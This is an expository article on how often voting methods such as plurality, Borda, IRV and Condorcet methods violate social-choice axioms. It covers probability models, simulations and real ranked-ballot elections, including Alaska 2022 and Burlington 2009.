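Tideman and Plassmann (2012), in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*, tested how accurately twelve models described the distribution of observed three-candidate elections, meaning how often different divisions of the voters among the six possible rankings occur. They used two sets of rankings, compiled from actual elections and from surveys. A spatial model did far better than the others. In later work, they found that elections simulated with this model had the same distribution, by various measures, as those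 in three data sets.

Plassmann and Tideman's model places voters on a plane, in a normal distribution that is equally wide in all directions. For each pair of the three candidates, a line separates the voters nearer to one from those nearer to the other. The three lines meet at a point and cut the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking, and the share of the distribution in a sector is the probability of that ranking. These probabilities depend only on the distance from the centre of the voters to the meeting point and on three angles. The model draws these four numbers at random from distributions fitted to real data.

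Independent draws from the six probabilities vary less than real ballots do, so the model adds variation. Even with a million voters, each ranking's share of the votes varies around its expected value about as much as it would in an independent sample of 331 people.

In large elections simulated this way, cycles occur about 0.085% of the time, or once in 1,200 elections, which is about a hundredth of the rate under IC. This may be too low for elections in general. Holliday's two cases among some 300 American elections suggest a rate several times higher, although two cases are very few and those elections could have more than three candidates. The fitted model covers only three candidates because fitting it to four requires integrals that Plassmann and Tideman had no algorithm to compute.

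They don't defend the model as an account of how people decide, and they cite work by Marc Henry and Ismael Mourifié that rejects it as one. This matters little for estimating frequencies, because a model that produces the right mix of ballots will give the right frequencies even if its explanation of the ballots is wrong. It would matter for predicting what happens when candidates change their positions.

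### Choices that change the numbers

Two studies that use the same model can still report very different frequencies, partly because they use different numbers of candidates. Under IC, adding a fourth candidate exactly doubles the limiting probability that there is no Condorcet winner, from 8.8% to 17.5%. Some violations cannot occur with only three candidates. For example, minimax with a fixed tie-breaking order can violate participation when there are four candidates, but a three-candidate study would find no violations.

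Failure rates also depend on whether the study includes lopsided elections. By Wilson and Pritchard's figures for IAC, plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 16/135 (11.9%) of large three-candidate elections that have one. But in 9/16 of all IAC elections, some candidate has more than half of the first places, so plurality cannot fail. Leaving these elections out raises the failure rate to 8/27 (29.6%), although the number of failures stays the same. IC almost never produces such elections when the electorate is large, because each of the three candidates gets close to a third of the first places. The higher rate is more useful to someone who expects close races, and the lower one to someone choosing a method for all of a country's elections.

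How a study treats truncated ballots can also affect the result. Suppose that 21 of the 35 voters with the ranking CBA in the 100-voter example write down only C. Now 40 ballots rank A above B and 39 rank B above A, so A replaces B as the Condorcet winner although no voter's preferences have changed. Real voters do not always rank every candidate, but random models usually generate complete rankings. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* (2026) describes this as natural because the researcher has full control over the data.

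Flanigan and Volić put the share of voters who rank only one candidate at about 35%. They also describe simulations, based on an American survey, in which Condorcet methods elected centrists more often than IRV did. Most of that difference disappeared once the simulations included truncated ballots, abstention and voters' errors about where the candidates stood.

Completing truncated ballots requires guessing the missing preferences. Plassmann and Tideman, for example, count a ballot that lists only C as half a vote for CAB and half for CBA. Leaving the ballots truncated makes real elections harder to compare with simulated ones, because the usual measures of how similar two elections are require complete rankings. *Distances Between Top-Truncated Elections of Different Sizes* aims to remove this limitation.

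### Whether any distribution is the right one

No source of test elections can give the true frequencies, because there is no single distribution of elections. A club choosing a treasurer and a country choosing a president differ in the number of voters, the number of candidates and how divided people are. The voting method also affects who runs. Nurmi argues that one cannot settle in the abstract whether profiles with a Condorcet winner are more common than profiles without one. In his view, simulations are mainly useful for showing how results change with the number of voters, the number of candidates and the distribution of rankings, not for predicting how often something will happen in real elections.

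Gehrlein and Lepelley reply that simple models can still show whether methods compare in the same way under different assumptions. Plassmann and Tideman provide some evidence that the methods do. They compare their own results with results for IAC and with those of Samuel Merrill, who used IC, and Hal Stern, who fitted a model to a 1980 election of the American Psychological Association. The table shows how often each of two methods fails to elect the Condorcet winner with three candidates.

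| Source of elections | Voters | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC | 25 | 20.9% | 9.2% |
| IAC | Many | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Model fitted to one real election | 201 | 13.4% | 5.1% |
| Fitted spatial model | 1,000,000 | 4.5% | 2.6% |

Plurality does worse than Borda in every row, but the size of the gap varies. Plurality fails more than twice as often as Borda under IC, but only a third more often under IAC. The failure rates themselves vary even more. Coombs's method, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places, fails less often than plurality or Borda in all three sources that cover it, but its failure rate is 3.7% under IC and 0.006% in Stern's model.

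Borda usually does better than plurality, but a different model could reverse their order. If 60 voters rank the candidates ABC and 40 rank them BCA, plurality elects A, the Condorcet winner, while Borda elects B by 140 points to 120. If most elections looked like this, Borda would do worse than plurality. Such elections seem to be rare, since in the fitted spatial model Borda passes over a candidate with a majority of first places in only 0.04% of large elections. With three candidates, no model can reverse IRV's advantage over plurality, because plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner whenever IRV does.

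Gehrlein and Lepelley also argue that if a paradox is rare even in models that exaggerate it, it must be very rare in reality. This is reasonable for majority cycles, which near-ties make more likely, but not for every violation. If each voter's ranking is drawn independently, using the proportions in the 100-voter example as probabilities, plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in almost every large election, far more often than under IC.

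Agreement between sources is also weak evidence when they share an assumption. The models in the table all assume complete rankings, so we can infer little from their agreement about elections in which a third of voters rank only one candidate. Some comparisons of voting methods come out differently even between similar models, as Nurmi found when he added small blocs of like-minded voters to IC electorates.

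## How often voting methods violate axioms in calculations and simulations

A violation frequency is the probability, under a stated model or data set, that a voting method violates a given axiom. For an axiom about a single profile, such as the Condorcet criterion, a researcher draws many profiles, finds the winner in each and calculates the share in which the method violates the axiom.

For an axiom that compares two profiles, the researcher draws only the first and checks whether any allowed change to it would produce a violation. In the earlier IRV example, with six ABC ballots, two BAC, four BCA and five CAB, A loses to C if both BAC voters raise A to first place. If only one does, B and C tie for the fewest first places, and C wins only if the tie-break eliminates B. The profile counts as a monotonicity violation if two voters may change their ballots, but if only one may, the result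 depends on the tie-break.

The measured frequency also depends on which direction of change researchers look for. After both voters have raised A, two of the eight ABC voters could make A win by moving A down to second place. A researcher who looks only for winners who would lose if voters raised them counts only the original profile, while one who also looks for losers who would win if voters lowered them counts the changed profile too. In either case, the frequency measures how often such a change exists, not how often voters would make it.

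A violation rate can cover all elections or only those in which a violation was possible. For example, a method can violate the Condorcet criterion only when there is a Condorcet winner. Under IAC, plurality fails to elect the Condorcet winner in 1/9 (11.1%) of all large three-candidate elections and in 11.9% of those that have one. The two rates are close because nearly all of these elections have a Condorcet winner. They differ much more for monotonicity violations under IRV.

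### Exact probabilities from volumes

The volume calculation that gave the frequency of Condorcet winners under IAC also works for axiom violations. If linear inequalities in the shares of the six rankings describe a violation, its probability is the volume they enclose divided by the volume of all possible elections.

Suppose that in a three-candidate election, IRV eliminates C and A then beats B. Raising A on some ballots can make A lose only if IRV now eliminates B and C beats A in the final count. C must already beat A head to head, because raising A never helps C against A. C must also already have more than a quarter of the first places. After the change, A has less than half of them, so B and C together have more than half, and C has more than B. C therefore has more than a quarter after the change, and had at least as many before it, because raising A cannot give C more first places.

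These conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the BAC voters are the first to raise A to the top of their ballots. They already prefer A to C, so their move does not affect that contest. If there are too few of them to push B below C, enough BCA voters do the same. B's remaining ballots then all rank C second, and they are about as numerous as C's first-place ballots. Because C's first-place share exceeds a quarter, the transfer roughly doubles it and gives C a majority.

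Write a, b and c for the candidates' shares of first places. Under IAC these shares have density 120abc. For given shares, the probability that C beats A is (1/2 − a)/b, and the probability that A beats B is (1/2 − b)/c. The probability of a violation with the candidates in these roles is therefore the integral of

120 × a × (1/2 − a) × (1/2 − b)

over the triangle of points (a, b) with corners (1/4, 1/2), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/3). The integral is 13/1728. The three candidates can fill the roles in six ways, so IRV violates monotonicity in 13/288, or 4.5%, of large elections under IAC.

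A monotonicity violation is possible only when all three candidates have more than a quarter of the first places, which happens in 17/128 (13.3%) of these elections. IRV violates monotonicity in 34% of those. Violations are therefore rare overall but common in tight three-way races. The conditions also imply that an IRV winner who is the Condorcet winner can never lose by gaining support in this way.

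### Exact counts for small electorates

Volumes give the probability only in the limit of many voters. For a given number of voters, n, calculating it requires counting the whole-number tallies that satisfy the inequalities. Ehrhart theory provides formulas for these counts. The formulas are polynomials in n whose coefficients can depend on the remainder when n is divided by some fixed number.

*Analyzing the Practical Relevance of Voting Paradoxes* (Brandt, Geist and Strobel, 2016) uses this theory to calculate how often minimax elects a Condorcet loser when there are four candidates. For minimax to elect a Condorcet loser D, the other three candidates must form a majority cycle, and D's worst defeat must be no larger than the worst defeat of any of them. These conditions are linear in the numbers of voters with each of the 24 possible rankings. The resulting formula has degree 23 in the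 total number of voters, and its coefficients repeat only every 5,040 voters.

The probability that minimax elects a Condorcet loser never exceeded 2.2% in any of the models studied, and it reached that maximum with three voters. Even that figure overstates the problem. With three voters, every margin in the cycle is one vote, so D, the Condorcet loser, can be elected only if its defeats are also by one vote, and then it only ties with the other three candidates. Electing a Condorcet loser counts against minimax in a table of axioms, but the possibility matters very little in practice.

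Brandt and colleagues later applied the method to the no-show paradox, a violation of the participation axiom. A simple example uses Copeland's method, with half a point for a head-to-head tie. Suppose B beats A by more than one vote, A beats C, and C beats B by exactly one vote. Each candidate has one win, and an alphabetical tie-break elects A. If a voter with the ranking CBA stays home, C and B tie. B then wins with one and a half points to A's one, and the voter prefers B to A.

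For an odd number of voters and three candidates, the number of tallies in which some voter can gain by abstaining under Copeland's method is

n⁴/192 − 5n²/96 + 3/64

out of (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4)(n + 5)/120 possible tallies. With 13 voters this is 140 out of 8,568, or 1.6%, the highest rate for any electorate. With 1,001 voters it is 0.06%. The rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/n because each violation requires some margin to have one exact value, such as C's one-vote win over B.

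Exact counting quickly becomes impractical as the number of candidates grows. For minimax with four candidates, Brandt and colleagues needed 168 sets of inequalities, and they expect the five-candidate case to remain infeasible for years. Most other figures come from simulation.

### Ten anomalies in three-candidate elections

Plassmann and Tideman simulated 16 million three-candidate elections with the spatial model they had fitted to real data. They drew a million elections for each of 16 electorate sizes, from 10 voters to 1,000,001, and applied 14 methods to each election. They recorded ties and nine paradoxes:

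- Four concern a single profile: passing over a Condorcet winner, electing a Condorcet loser, passing over a majority's first choice, and electing a majority's last choice.
- Three concern a single voter, who harms a winner by raising her, or gets a better result by truncating a ballot or by staying home.
- In another, a candidate wins in each of two districts but loses when officials combine the ballots.
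- In the last, the winner changes when a losing candidate drops out.

The table shows how often at least one anomaly occurred, leaving out the paradox of combined districts, which required separate simulations. Anti-plurality elects the candidate with the fewest last places. Black's method elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Nanson's method repeatedly eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is average or below. Kemeny's method picks the same winner as minimax when there are three candidates. The Condorcet-IRV row gives results for Alternative Smith, which is equivalent to Condorcet-IRV for three candidates and an odd number of voters.

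| Method | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,000,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-plurality | 34.47% | 17.41% | 13.82% |
| Plurality | 18.81% | 7.58% | 4.56% |
| Borda | 11.96% | 4.79% | 2.66% |
| IRV | 4.90% | 1.08% | 0.39% |
| Black | 6.00% | 0.62% | 0.09% |
| Condorcet-IRV | 3.79% | 0.55% | 0.09% |
| Kemeny | 2.79% | 0.48% | 0.09% |
| Nanson | 2.79% | 0.48% | 0.09% |

Nearly all the violations in the last column are cases where the winner changes when a loser drops out. If a method doesn't elect the Condorcet winner, that candidate wins once the third candidate withdraws. If there is a majority cycle, any winner would lose after some other candidate withdrew. The rate of this paradox is therefore the rate of cycles, about 0.09% in this model, plus the method's rate of Condorcet failures, which is 4.48% for plurality, 0.31% for IRV and zero for Condorcet methods. Condorcet methods thus lead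 in large elections only if these two kinds of failure count as faults. Someone who, like Saari, thinks the Borda winner can be the better choice has no reason to accept that ranking.

In smaller elections the Condorcet methods differ, and Plassmann and Tideman conclude that Black's and Nanson's methods did best. With three candidates, Nanson's method never gave an individual voter a reason to abstain or truncate a ballot. Black's method sometimes did, but it produced far fewer ties when the number of voters was even. With 10 voters, it tied in 6.5% of elections, compared with 14.9% for Nanson's method and 20.8% for Kemeny's. When two candidates tie head to head, Black's method can use Borda scores, which seldom tie. Plassmann and Tideman prefer Black's method to Nanson's because everyone can see a tie, whereas few voters would know enough about the other ballots to tell when truncating their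 own would help.

A method that avoids ties can pass over the only candidate who loses to no one. In one of their examples, with 50 voters, B beats A by 26 to 24, A beats C by 35 to 15, and B and C tie. Black's method elects A, who has the highest Borda score, instead of the unbeaten B.

The case for these two methods is also weaker when groups of voters can act together. In elections with 101 voters, some group could gain by truncating its ballots in 5.7% of elections under Black's method and 3.7% under Nanson's or Kemeny's, but only 0.5% under Condorcet-IRV. In electorates of a million, all the Condorcet methods have the same overall rate, so that rate gives no reason to choose one over another.

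For IRV, single-voter violations of monotonicity occurred in 0.14% of elections with 101 voters and in none with a million. Group violations occurred in 0.86% of elections with 101 voters. Plassmann and Tideman could not simulate group violations in larger elections because the computing time grows too quickly. But if extra support can make an IRV winner lose, that winner is never the Condorcet winner, so the group rate cannot exceed the combined rate of Condorcet failures and cycles. This upper limit is about 0.4% in their largest elections, less than a tenth of the 4.5% group rate under IAC.

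### Arrow's conditions with up to six candidates

*Evaluating Fairness of Voting Systems* (Pandit and Cutrone, 2023) simulated 13 methods of ranking all the candidates, with three to six candidates and up to 10,000 voters. Each setting used 10,000 profiles drawn from IC or IAC. All the methods accept every profile and none is dictatorial, so the simulations tested the other three of Arrow's conditions.

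The table gives the share of 100-voter profiles under IAC in which each method satisfied all the conditions. Ranked pairs accepts majority preferences one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle. Pairwise majority ranks each pair by majority, even if the result is a cycle.

| Method | 3 candidates | 4 candidates | 5 candidates | 6 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
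| Pairwise majority | 92.8% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 21.9% |
| Ranked pairs | 24.3% | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Borda | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Plurality, IRV, minimax | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Nearly all the failures, except those of pairwise majority, were violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Pareto violations occurred in less than 1% of profiles with at least 10 voters.

Plurality always violates IIA. Suppose it ranks A above B. If every voter who prefers A to B moves C to the top, no one's preference between A and B changes, but A has no first places left and cannot stay above B. Voters can do this in any profile, so the 100% violation rate reflects how many changes to the ballots the axiom allows.

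The rates at which voting methods violate IIA are little help in choosing between them. With three candidates, minimax violates IIA every time and ranked pairs about 76% of the time, but barring ties, the two methods elect the same winner and differ only in how they order the losers. With five or more candidates, every method that always produces a ranking violates IIA almost every time.

Pairwise majority does better because it fails only when there is a cycle, though it may then not identify a winner. But a cycle among the losers also counts as a failure here, even though it would not stop the Condorcet winner from being elected.

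The rates for IIA are lower bounds, because Pandit and Cutrone searched at random for changes that would reveal a violation and could have missed some. For Copeland's method and Coombs's method with three candidates under IAC, they found violations in a share of profiles about 20 percentage points higher than Dougherty and Heckelman had found in 2020. So the measured rate for an axiom that compares profiles can depend on the search algorithm as well as on the voting method and the model.

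### The no-show paradox with many candidates

Brandt and colleagues also simulated single-voter violations of participation with up to 30 candidates under five models. The table shows the highest rate they found at any number of voters, both under IAC and under a two-dimensional spatial model.

| Method | 4 candidates, IAC | 4 candidates, spatial | 30 candidates, IAC | 30 candidates, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
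| Minimax | 0.56% | 0.14% | 28.0% | 2.31% |
| Nanson | 2.76% | 0.44% | 34.8% | 2.38% |
| Copeland | 5.54% | 0.91% | 31.0% | 4.28% |
| Black | 3.73% | 1.62% | 5.12% | 7.70% |

With four candidates, minimax violates participation least often of these methods under both models. With 30 candidates, Black's method violates it least often under IAC and most often under the spatial model. Its violations occur only when one voter can create or remove a Condorcet winner, because otherwise the method behaves like Borda, which satisfies participation. With 30 candidates, profiles that have or nearly have a Condorcet winner are rare under IAC but common under the spatial model.

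So IC and IAC do not always give worst-case estimates. They overestimate how often the paradox occurs under the other three methods but underestimate it for Black's. Few political elections have 30 candidates, so the columns for four candidates are more relevant to them. For a committee ranking dozens of proposals, the other two columns matter more, and so does which model resembles its members' opinions.

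### An adversary who chooses the distribution

All these figures depend on a particular distribution of profiles. In *The Smoothed Satisfaction of Voting Axioms*, Xia (2021) instead starts from a set of distributions over rankings. An adversary assigns each voter a distribution from the set, and the voters then draw their ballots independently. Xia asks how quickly the probability of a violation falls as the electorate grows, even when the adversary picks the distributions that make a violation most likely. The model is semi-random because the adversary controls the distributions but not the draws.

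Suppose the set contains one distribution for each ranking of three candidates, and each distribution gives its own ranking a probability of 50% and the other five 10% each. The adversary can copy the 100-voter example by assigning 40% of the voters the distribution that favours ABC, 35% the one for CBA, 13% the one for BAC and 12% the one for BCA. The expected first-place shares are then 36% for A, 34% for C and 30% for B, but B beats A by 54% to 46% and C by 56% to 44%. The randomness shrinks every margin to two fifths but reverses none. As the electorate grows, the probability that plurality elects B, the Condorcet winner, falls exponentially towards zero. The same is true of IRV, which still eliminates B first.

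The adversary can do much less to cause violations of participation. Xia proves that, for many common methods, the worst-case probability that one voter can gain by abstaining falls in proportion to 1/√n if the set allows the adversary to make all rankings equally likely on average. The adversary can aim for a tie, where one voter can change the result, but random variation still spreads the margin over about √n votes. Under IAC, margins spread over a range proportional to n, so the no-show rate for Copeland's method falls faster, as 1/n.

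A theorem in *Semi-Random Impossibilities of Condorcet Criterion* shows that no method can avoid this problem. It requires at least four candidates and a set of distributions with three properties:

- Some positive number is a lower bound on the probability of every ranking under every distribution in the set.
- The set is closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.
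- Some weighted average of distributions in the set makes all rankings equally likely.

Then, for every voting method, every n ≥ 12 and every group size B between 1 and √n, the adversary can assign distributions so that, with probability at least kB/√n, the method either fails to elect a Condorcet winner or allows some group of at most B voters to gain by not voting. Here k > 0 is a constant that depends only on the number of candidates and the set.

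The proof extends a tree-shaped proof of Moulin's theorem, which starts from one profile and adds or removes voters, depending on who wins, until the method must have violated one of the two axioms. Xia enlarges the tree so that its steps involve about √n voters, and reverses ballots in batches of B to keep the size of the electorate fixed. If reversing a batch elects someone those voters originally ranked above the previous winner, then either they could have gained by abstaining before the reversal, or voters with the reversed ranking could now gain by abstaining. Each tree contains about 20√n/B profiles and at least one violation. Violations therefore make up a share of at least order B/√n of the profiles near an even split between all rankings, and the adversary can make such profiles likely.

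For single voters, minimax, Copeland's method and ranked pairs already achieve the best possible rate of decline. Another Condorcet method could still reduce the constant, but the theorem does not estimate it, so the result cannot be used to predict how often violations would occur in a town with 10,000 voters. The lower bound is higher for larger groups, and if B is √n, or 1,000 voters in an electorate of a million, it does not shrink as the electorate grows.

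### Whether rates for different axioms can be added

Adding up each method's violation rates and choosing the method with the smallest total is misleading, partly because violations overlap. In Plassmann and Tideman's largest elections, plurality fails to elect an existing Condorcet winner in 4.48% of cases, elects a Condorcet loser in 0.31%, and has a winner who depends on a losing candidate in 4.56%. These rates add up to 9.35%, but only 4.56% of the elections contain any of these failures, because the first two always occur with the third.

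The sum is still the expected number of violations per election, however much they overlap. Using it to measure harm assumes that an election with two violations is twice as bad as one with a single violation. That may be reasonable if one violation is an unfair result and the other gives voters a reason to stay home, but not if both axioms describe the same mistake, such as passing over a candidate who would have won a two-way race.

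A method's average violation rate depends on which axioms are included. In *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured how often 14 methods of electing committees violate 13 axioms, and gave each axiom equal weight. With seven candidates, the average violation rate was 2.1% for a version of Borda, 23.7% for committees chosen at random, and 1.7% for a neural network they trained to minimize violations. But any method that satisfies a certain six of these axioms also satisfies the other seven, and averaging over only those six can change the order of the methods. Over all 13 axioms, the average is 4.8% for the single transferable vote and 4.9% for the method of equal shares, which gives voters equal budgets to spend on candidates they approve. Over the six, the averages are 10.0% and 9.1%.

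Rates can also be incomparable because they are based on different changes to the ballots. With 101 voters under Borda, a single voter can gain by truncating their ballot in 0.9% of elections, but some group of voters can gain by truncating theirs in 20.3%. Either figure could be added to the rate of Condorcet failures, which involves no change to the ballots, and the axioms don't determine which one to use.

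The choice of method sometimes doesn't depend on the weights. Xia notes that under IC, single-voter violations of participation become vanishingly rare as the electorate grows, while Condorcet failures under plurality, Borda and IRV do not. Anyone who gives both axioms a fixed positive weight will therefore prefer minimax or Copeland's method to those three once the electorate is large enough. But if groups of √n voters can abstain together, violations of participation no longer vanish under Condorcet methods, and the choice again depends on the weights.

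## How often axioms are violated in real ranked-ballot elections

Many places that use ranked ballots publish them, so researchers can check how often a method violated an axiom in real elections. The easiest thing to check is whether an election had a Condorcet winner. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted the Condorcet winners in four collections of ballots.

| Source | Elections | With a Condorcet winner | Average candidates | Average voters |
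|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 536 (99.6%) | 5 | 70,794 |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) | 7 | 5,125 |
| Australia | 328 | 328 (100%) | 6 | 48,475 |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) | 9 | 33 |

The polls come from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website for ranked votes, and the averages in that row cover only the polls with a Condorcet winner. With nine options, a Condorcet winner must win eight head-to-head comparisons, and with 33 ballots a few votes can decide each one. Ties are also more likely in small groups, and a single tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. For example, if two voters rank the options ABC and BAC, A and B tie and no option beats all the others. The 26% of polls without a Condorcet winner is therefore not the rate of majority cycles, and it is a poor guide to elections with thousands of voters.

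Both American exceptions were cycles with one very narrow margin. In a 2021 city council election in Minneapolis, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. If eight of the voters who preferred Worlobah to Arab had preferred Arab, Arab would have been the Condorcet winner. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, the narrowest margin was 46 votes.

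### How often IRV elects the Condorcet winner

Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, collected the ballots from 182 single-winner elections in which no candidate had a majority of first-place votes. A Condorcet winner existed in 181 of them, and IRV elected that candidate in 179. The two failures (1.1%) were the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and the August 2022 special election for Alaska's US House seat. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, identify two more failures from 2021: a mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and the ballots from a multi-seat city council election in Moab, Utah.

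Flanigan and Volić report that IRV and Condorcet methods choose the same winner in more than 99% of the roughly 3,000 elections they surveyed. Both do much better than plurality and Borda on numerous measures. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods*, which covers about 4,000 elections, some 2,000 of them political, similarly concludes that the choice between IRV and a Condorcet method will make little practical difference. These studies use many of the same ballots, so they are not independent confirmations.

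The two methods always pick the same winner when a candidate has more than half of the first-place votes, so these elections raise the rate of agreement without testing either method.

### Alaska 2022 and Burlington 2009

In the Alaska election, two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin, ran against a Democrat, Mary Peltola. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) gives the ballots, leaving out write-in candidates.

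| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 47,407 | Peltola, Begich, Palin |
| 4,645 | Peltola, Palin, Begich |
| 23,747 | Peltola only |
| 34,049 | Palin, Begich, Peltola |
| 3,652 | Palin, Peltola, Begich |
| 21,272 | Palin only |
| 27,053 | Begich, Palin, Peltola |
| 15,467 | Begich, Peltola, Palin |
| 11,290 | Begich only |

Begich had 53,810 first-place votes, against 58,973 for Palin and 75,799 for Peltola, so IRV eliminated him first. Peltola then beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. But Begich was the Condorcet winner, in the same position as B in the 100-voter example. When unranked candidates are counted as tied for last, voters preferred him to Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and to Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.

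Peltola won, but Palin was a spoiler: Begich beat Palin head to head and would have won the election if she had not run.

Peltola could also have lost by winning over some of Palin's supporters. If 6,000 of the people who ranked only Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second, Palin would have dropped below Begich. IRV would then have eliminated Palin instead of Begich, and Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. Any number of these switches from 5,164 to 8,407 would have made Peltola lose, because Palin was 5,163 first places ahead of Begich and Begich's head-to-head lead over Peltola was 8,408.

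The same range applies to a violation of participation. If between 5,164 and 8,407 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola third had stayed at home, Begich would have won, and those voters would have got their second choice instead of their third.

Burlington's election followed a similar pattern. When three candidates remained, the Democrat Andy Montroll had 2,554 first-place votes, the Progressive mayor Bob Kiss 2,982 and the Republican Kurt Wright 3,297. IRV eliminated Montroll and elected Kiss, although Montroll beat Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Wright was the spoiler. Kiss would also have lost if 750 of Wright's voters (450 who ranked only Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second) had ranked Kiss first instead.

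But no group of voters in Burlington could have gained by staying home. At least 744 of Wright's voters would have had to abstain for Wright to be eliminated instead of Montroll. Only those who preferred Montroll to Kiss would have had a reason to abstain, and Montroll led Kiss by just 590 votes, so without those 744 ballots Kiss would have beaten Montroll anyway.

### Monotonicity, participation and spoiler failures

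The table gives Graham-Squire and McCune's counts for IRV in the 182 American elections.

| Failure | Elections |
|---|---|
| IRV does not elect the Condorcet winner | 2 |
| The winner changes if one or more losers withdraw | 3 |
| The winner could lose by moving up on some ballots | 3 |
| A loser could win by moving down on some ballots | 2 |
| Some voters could gain by staying at home or truncating their ballots | 1 |
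| Some voters could gain by moving a compromise candidate up to first place | 7 |

Only eight elections had any of these failures, and three of them (Alaska, Burlington and the Minneapolis election with a majority cycle) account for 13 of the 18 entries. In Minneapolis, IRV eliminated Gordon, and Arab then lost narrowly to Worlobah. If 80 voters who ranked Arab first and Gordon second had swapped the two, IRV would have eliminated Worlobah by a single vote, and Arab would have beaten Gordon. A majority cycle among three candidates makes a spoiler failure unavoidable, so the one in Minneapolis is harder to blame on IRV.

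Some of these counts may be too low. Nobody has a complete test for monotonicity or participation failures when there are many candidates and truncated ballots, so the researchers used programs that search for ballot changes that produce a failure. These programs could miss some failures.

The largest search, *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023), examined 1,079 elections and found at least one failure in 62 (5.7%). In 23, a winner could have lost by moving up on some ballots, and in 17, a loser could have won by moving down on some. In 39, if some voters had abstained, a candidate they preferred would have replaced a winner. In another nine, a losing candidate would have won if fewer seats had been available.

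All but 30 of these elections filled several seats by the single transferable vote, so the 5.7% is not an estimate for IRV. The single transferable vote has additional ways to fail. For example, a few ballots can change the round in which a candidate reaches the quota needed for a seat, and so change where surplus votes go. One of the 30 single-winner elections had a failure, a 2017 by-election in Perth. The winner would have lost if 151 people who ranked only one of the other candidates had put the winner first instead.

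Details of the counting rules also matter in elections with several seats. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, McCune and Wilson, 2024) found that removing a losing candidate would have changed the set of winners in 49 of 999 Scottish elections, compared with 24 under Meek's version of the single transferable vote.

IRV does much worse on consistency, which requires that a candidate who wins in each of two districts also wins when their ballots are combined. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) asked whether an election's voters can be divided into two groups so that a candidate who lost the full election wins in both. They conclude that IRV is highly susceptible to this in three-candidate elections.

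One example is a 2022 election for the Alaska Senate. Cathy Giessel won and was the Condorcet winner. But one can divide the 16,709 voters into groups of 1,614 and 15,095 so that Roger Holland wins in both. In the smaller group, Roselynn Cacy is eliminated first and Holland beats Giessel 737 to 735. In the larger group, Giessel is eliminated with 5,029 first-place votes, against 5,031 for Holland and 5,035 for Cacy, and Holland then beats Cacy. A different division lets Cacy win in both groups.

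The rate is this high only because any division of the voters counts, however artificial. Holland would have a much stronger complaint if the two groups were actual districts. Plassmann and Tideman used a stricter test in their simulations. They generated two electorates separately and checked whether both had the same winner before combining them.

### Rates among elections where a failure was possible

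Most elections cannot produce these failures, so including those elections makes the failure rates look low. A study by Adam Graham-Squire and N. Zayatz, which McCune and Graham-Squire summarize, found only one election, Burlington's, in which the winner could have lost by gaining support.

| Elections counted | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All IRV elections studied | 1 of 135 | 0.7% |
| Those that went to a second round | 1 of 37 | 2.7% |
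| Competitive three-candidate elections | 1 of 13 | 7.7% |

The last rate is ten times the first but much less certain. Even if the 13 competitive elections were a random sample, one failure among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 36%. The real ballots therefore do not rule out the 34% rate that IAC gives for tight three-way races.

Graham-Squire and McCune studied 182 elections in which no candidate won a first-round majority. They estimate that at least 100 other American IRV elections had a majority winner, and including these would lower the rate at which IRV misses the Condorcet winner from 1.1% to 0.7% or less. McCune and Graham-Squire also cite an analysis, based on incomplete preference data, that put monotonicity failures at 1.4% of all elections but 33% of extremely close ones. Calia, Conigliari and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Counting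 Methods Using Documented Ranked Preference Elections*, likewise found that counting methods disagree more often as an election gets closer to a tie.

IRV rarely fails overall, but failure is a serious possibility in a close race between three strong candidates. A city that elects dozens of officials may care most about the overall rate. But that rate includes landslides, so it should offer little reassurance to voters who already expect a three-way race.

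### Possible biases in the recorded ballots

Voters cast nearly all of these ballots under IRV or the single transferable vote. Flanigan and Volić accept that critics can fairly object to using such ballots to judge other methods, because voters and candidates might behave differently under those methods.

Strategic voting could hide some of IRV's failures. If 2,582 of the Alaskans who ranked Palin first and Begich second had put Begich first, he would have won, and IRV would appear to have elected the Condorcet winner. There is little evidence that many people vote this way. When Alaska held a regular election for the same seat three months later, with the same three main candidates, Palin again led Begich by about 5,000 first-place votes. This time Peltola was the Condorcet winner and won. However, one repeat election cannot establish how voters behave elsewhere.

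The bias is probably larger for other methods. Under IRV, a ballot's lower rankings count only after its higher choices are eliminated, so ranking a strong rival last doesn't help the voter's favourite. Under a Condorcet method, doing so can make that rival lose a head-to-head comparison. Ballots from IRV elections may therefore make Condorcet methods look better than they would in use, and exaggerate how often they would agree with IRV. These ballots may also make plurality look worse than it would in use, because some supporters of weak candidates would switch to a stronger one under plurality.

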